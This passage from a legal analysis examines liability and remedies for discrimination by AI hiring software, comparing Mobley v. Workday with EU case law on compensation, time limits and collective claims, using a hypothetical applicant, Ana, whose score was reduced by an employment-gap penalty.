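Other EU laws fill little of the gap. Under the GDPR, a vendor that breaks its own duties can owe damages alongside the employer. The 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, but according to its preamble, discrimination by itself does not give rise to a claim under the directive. In practice, the employer will pay the applicant and try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. The employer also bears the risk of the vendor's secrecy, because it cannot justify the gap penalty if the vendor will not explain it.

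### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts have gone further on vendor liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the case proceed. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to its tools the task of rejecting or advancing applicants.

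At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Without a claim against the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable. Vendor liability is less necessary in EU law, because employers are liable without fault and ignorance would hardly be a defence. A claim against the vendor would still be useful in Europe, since the vendor holds the records and can change the tool for all its customers.

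The theory has a limit, which Judge Lin repeated in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025). A vendor is not liable if its software only applies criteria that the employer selected, like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age. Ana's vendor is an intermediate case, because the company supplied the old marks but the vendor's algorithm turned them into a gap penalty that nobody had requested.

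That order allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. The judge reasoned that their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. They can seek an order against the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have got the job, although their qualifications could affect damages. Under this approach, an applicant whose score varies from run to run could complain of the reduced chance itself.

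In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

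The next dispute is largely about causation. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November Workday asked the judge to split them up and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, that recruiters at each employer made the decisions, and that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not yet ruled, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

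An EU applicant could more easily find out whether the tool scored her, because she can ask the employer for her data. The comparison between employers with and without the feature would be a serious point in Europe too. If firms that do not use the tool reject the same people at the same rate, the tool did not cause the rejections. But statements from people whom nearly every employer rejected can hardly reveal a moderate difference in rates.

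The legal basis of the case is also less secure than its EU counterpart. Mr Mobley relies on disparate impact, the American version of indirect discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using that theory in enforcement, after the employment regulator had supported Mr Mobley against Workday. Private claims can continue. The directives require EU Member States to enforce the rule against indirect discrimination, so a Member State could not abandon it in this way.

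### Compensation

The equality directives let Member States choose the sanction, but it must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. If a state chooses compensation, the amount must match the loss and deter employers. In *M. Helen Marshall v Southampton and South-West Hampshire Area Health Authority* (1993), a dismissal case, the Court of Justice ruled out both a fixed ceiling on compensation and a refusal to pay interest.

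In *Draehmpaehl*, the Court of Justice applied these ideas to hiring. In 1994 a Hamburg firm advertised for an "experienced female assistant" and never answered Nils Draehmpaehl's application. He claimed three and a half months' pay, but German law capped compensation at three months' pay per applicant and six months' pay for all claimants together.

The Court of Justice held that a state may not impose a special cap of three months' pay on compensation for an applicant who would have got the job without the discrimination. It may impose that cap if a better-qualified candidate would have been hired anyway, because the applicant then lost only fair consideration. The employer, which has all the applications, must prove that the claimant would not have been hired even without the discrimination. The Court also rejected the cap on the total awarded to all claimants, because German law had no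 such limit for comparable claims.

The company Ana applied to invited 96 people for one post, so it will argue that someone else would have got the job anyway. That is probably true, but the company never interviewed her, and it has to prove that the person it hired was better qualified by some measure other than the disputed score. If it succeeded and the job paid €3,000 a month, the German ceiling of three months' salary would limit her compensation to €9,000.

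With a fixed minimum score of 70, sixteen of the 200 women with a gap missed an invitation only because of the penalty. If they all claimed, the company could owe up to €144,000 on this basis. Another 176 lost 5 points but would have missed the cut-off anyway. Unlike Mr Draehmpaehl, they did have their applications assessed. The Court has not decided whether a lower score that did not affect the outcome counts as a loss.

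Few claimants can demand the job itself, and the German act expressly excludes that claim. The act also lets an employer that was not at fault avoid paying for financial loss, which is hard to reconcile with *Draehmpaehl*.

A company may prefer to pay compensation rather than have its software examined in court. In *Braathens* (2021), a Swedish airline offered to pay the compensation that a passenger claimed for ethnic discrimination, but denied that it had discriminated. The Court held that the passenger must still be able to obtain a ruling on whether discrimination took place. Ana could rely on that judgment to refuse a payment that came without an explanation, if she was willing to continue the case.

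### Time limits when nobody knows about the tool

Susanne Bulicke was 41 when she answered an advertisement for a "young team" of people aged 18 to 35. The firm rejected her by telephone on 19 November 2007 and hired two people aged 20 and 22. She sued on 29 January 2008, and the first court held that she had missed the two-month limit for complaining to the employer. In *Bulicke* the Court of Justice accepted that two months was long enough, partly because employers should not have to keep recruitment files for too long. It was concerned about when the two months began, because an applicant may not discover the discrimination within two months of the rejection.

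Ms Bulicke could suspect age discrimination from the advertisement, but Ana has only a rejection e-mail that gives no reasons. National courts will have to decide whether the time limit for her claim starts when she learns that software rejected her, that the gap lowered her score by 5 points, or that such penalties fall mainly on women. The second seems the earliest reasonable point, because until then she cannot identify the practice she is complaining about. The company may take up to three months to answer a complex request for her data, so a time limit that started with the rejection could expire before she got the answer.

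A 2024 ruling supports a generous reading. German law gave a dismissed woman three weeks to sue if she knew she was pregnant, but only two weeks to ask for permission to sue late if she found out later through no fault of her own. The Court of Justice considered that two weeks appeared too short.

If an applicant never learns of the tool, the time limit for her claim may never start to run, but this helps her little if the company has deleted the files. From December 2027, employers must tell applicants about high-risk tools, and companies will probably argue that this notice starts the time limit. That argument should fail, because an applicant can know that software was used without knowing that it discriminated.

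### Claims without an identified victim

An equality body or association may be able to sue without an individual complainant. The Belgian equality body did so in *Feryn*, where the Court suggested that suitable sanctions could include a published finding of discrimination, an order to stop the discrimination backed by a periodic fine, or damages for the body that sued. Ordering an employer to stop using a screening tool's penalty for employment gaps would help future applicants more than compensating one applicant.

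*NH* (2020) concerned an Italian lawyer who said on the radio that he would never hire a gay person in his firm, although he was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers sued him, and the Court held that Italy could let the association claim damages even though there was no identifiable victim. The statement only needed a link to hiring that was more than hypothetical, and a hiring tool in daily use has a much closer link.

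EU law permits such claims but does not require every state to allow them. The 2024 directives on equality bodies guarantee those bodies a role in court, but a state can meet that duty by letting the body support or represent a victim. In a state that does only this, someone must still find an applicant like Ana.

### A remedy from the general principle alone

Where the ground is listed, courts can rely on the principle to disapply an obstacle in a national statute, as in *Egenberger*. If Ana sued in Germany over sex discrimination and the company denied fault, she could ask the court to disapply the fault requirement for financial loss.

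A court would have less guidance on the typing pattern. If it accepted, against the weight of the case law, that the principle forbade the company to use the data, the closest guide would be *Raccanelli* (2008), in which a doctoral researcher at a private German research society alleged nationality discrimination. The Court held that a private body must respect the Treaty ban on such discrimination, but that EU law prescribes no particular consequence for breaking it. The national court had to decide what compensation its own law allowed, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness.

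Those national rules may require Ana to prove fault and financial loss. She could not claim the three months' pay under the German act, which covers only the grounds it lists. A claim against the state would probably fail too, because it requires a sufficiently serious breach, and no EU rule clearly requires governments to ban selection by typing pattern.

The court also could not give her what the favoured group received. That remedy was possible in *Cresco*, where the benefit was a holiday, but the company cannot give every applicant the job. The GDPR would offer firmer ground for damages, but they would only compensate her for harm she can prove, with nothing added to deter the company. A judge might declare the typing criterion unlawful and order the company to score her application again without it, but by then somebody else would probably have the job.
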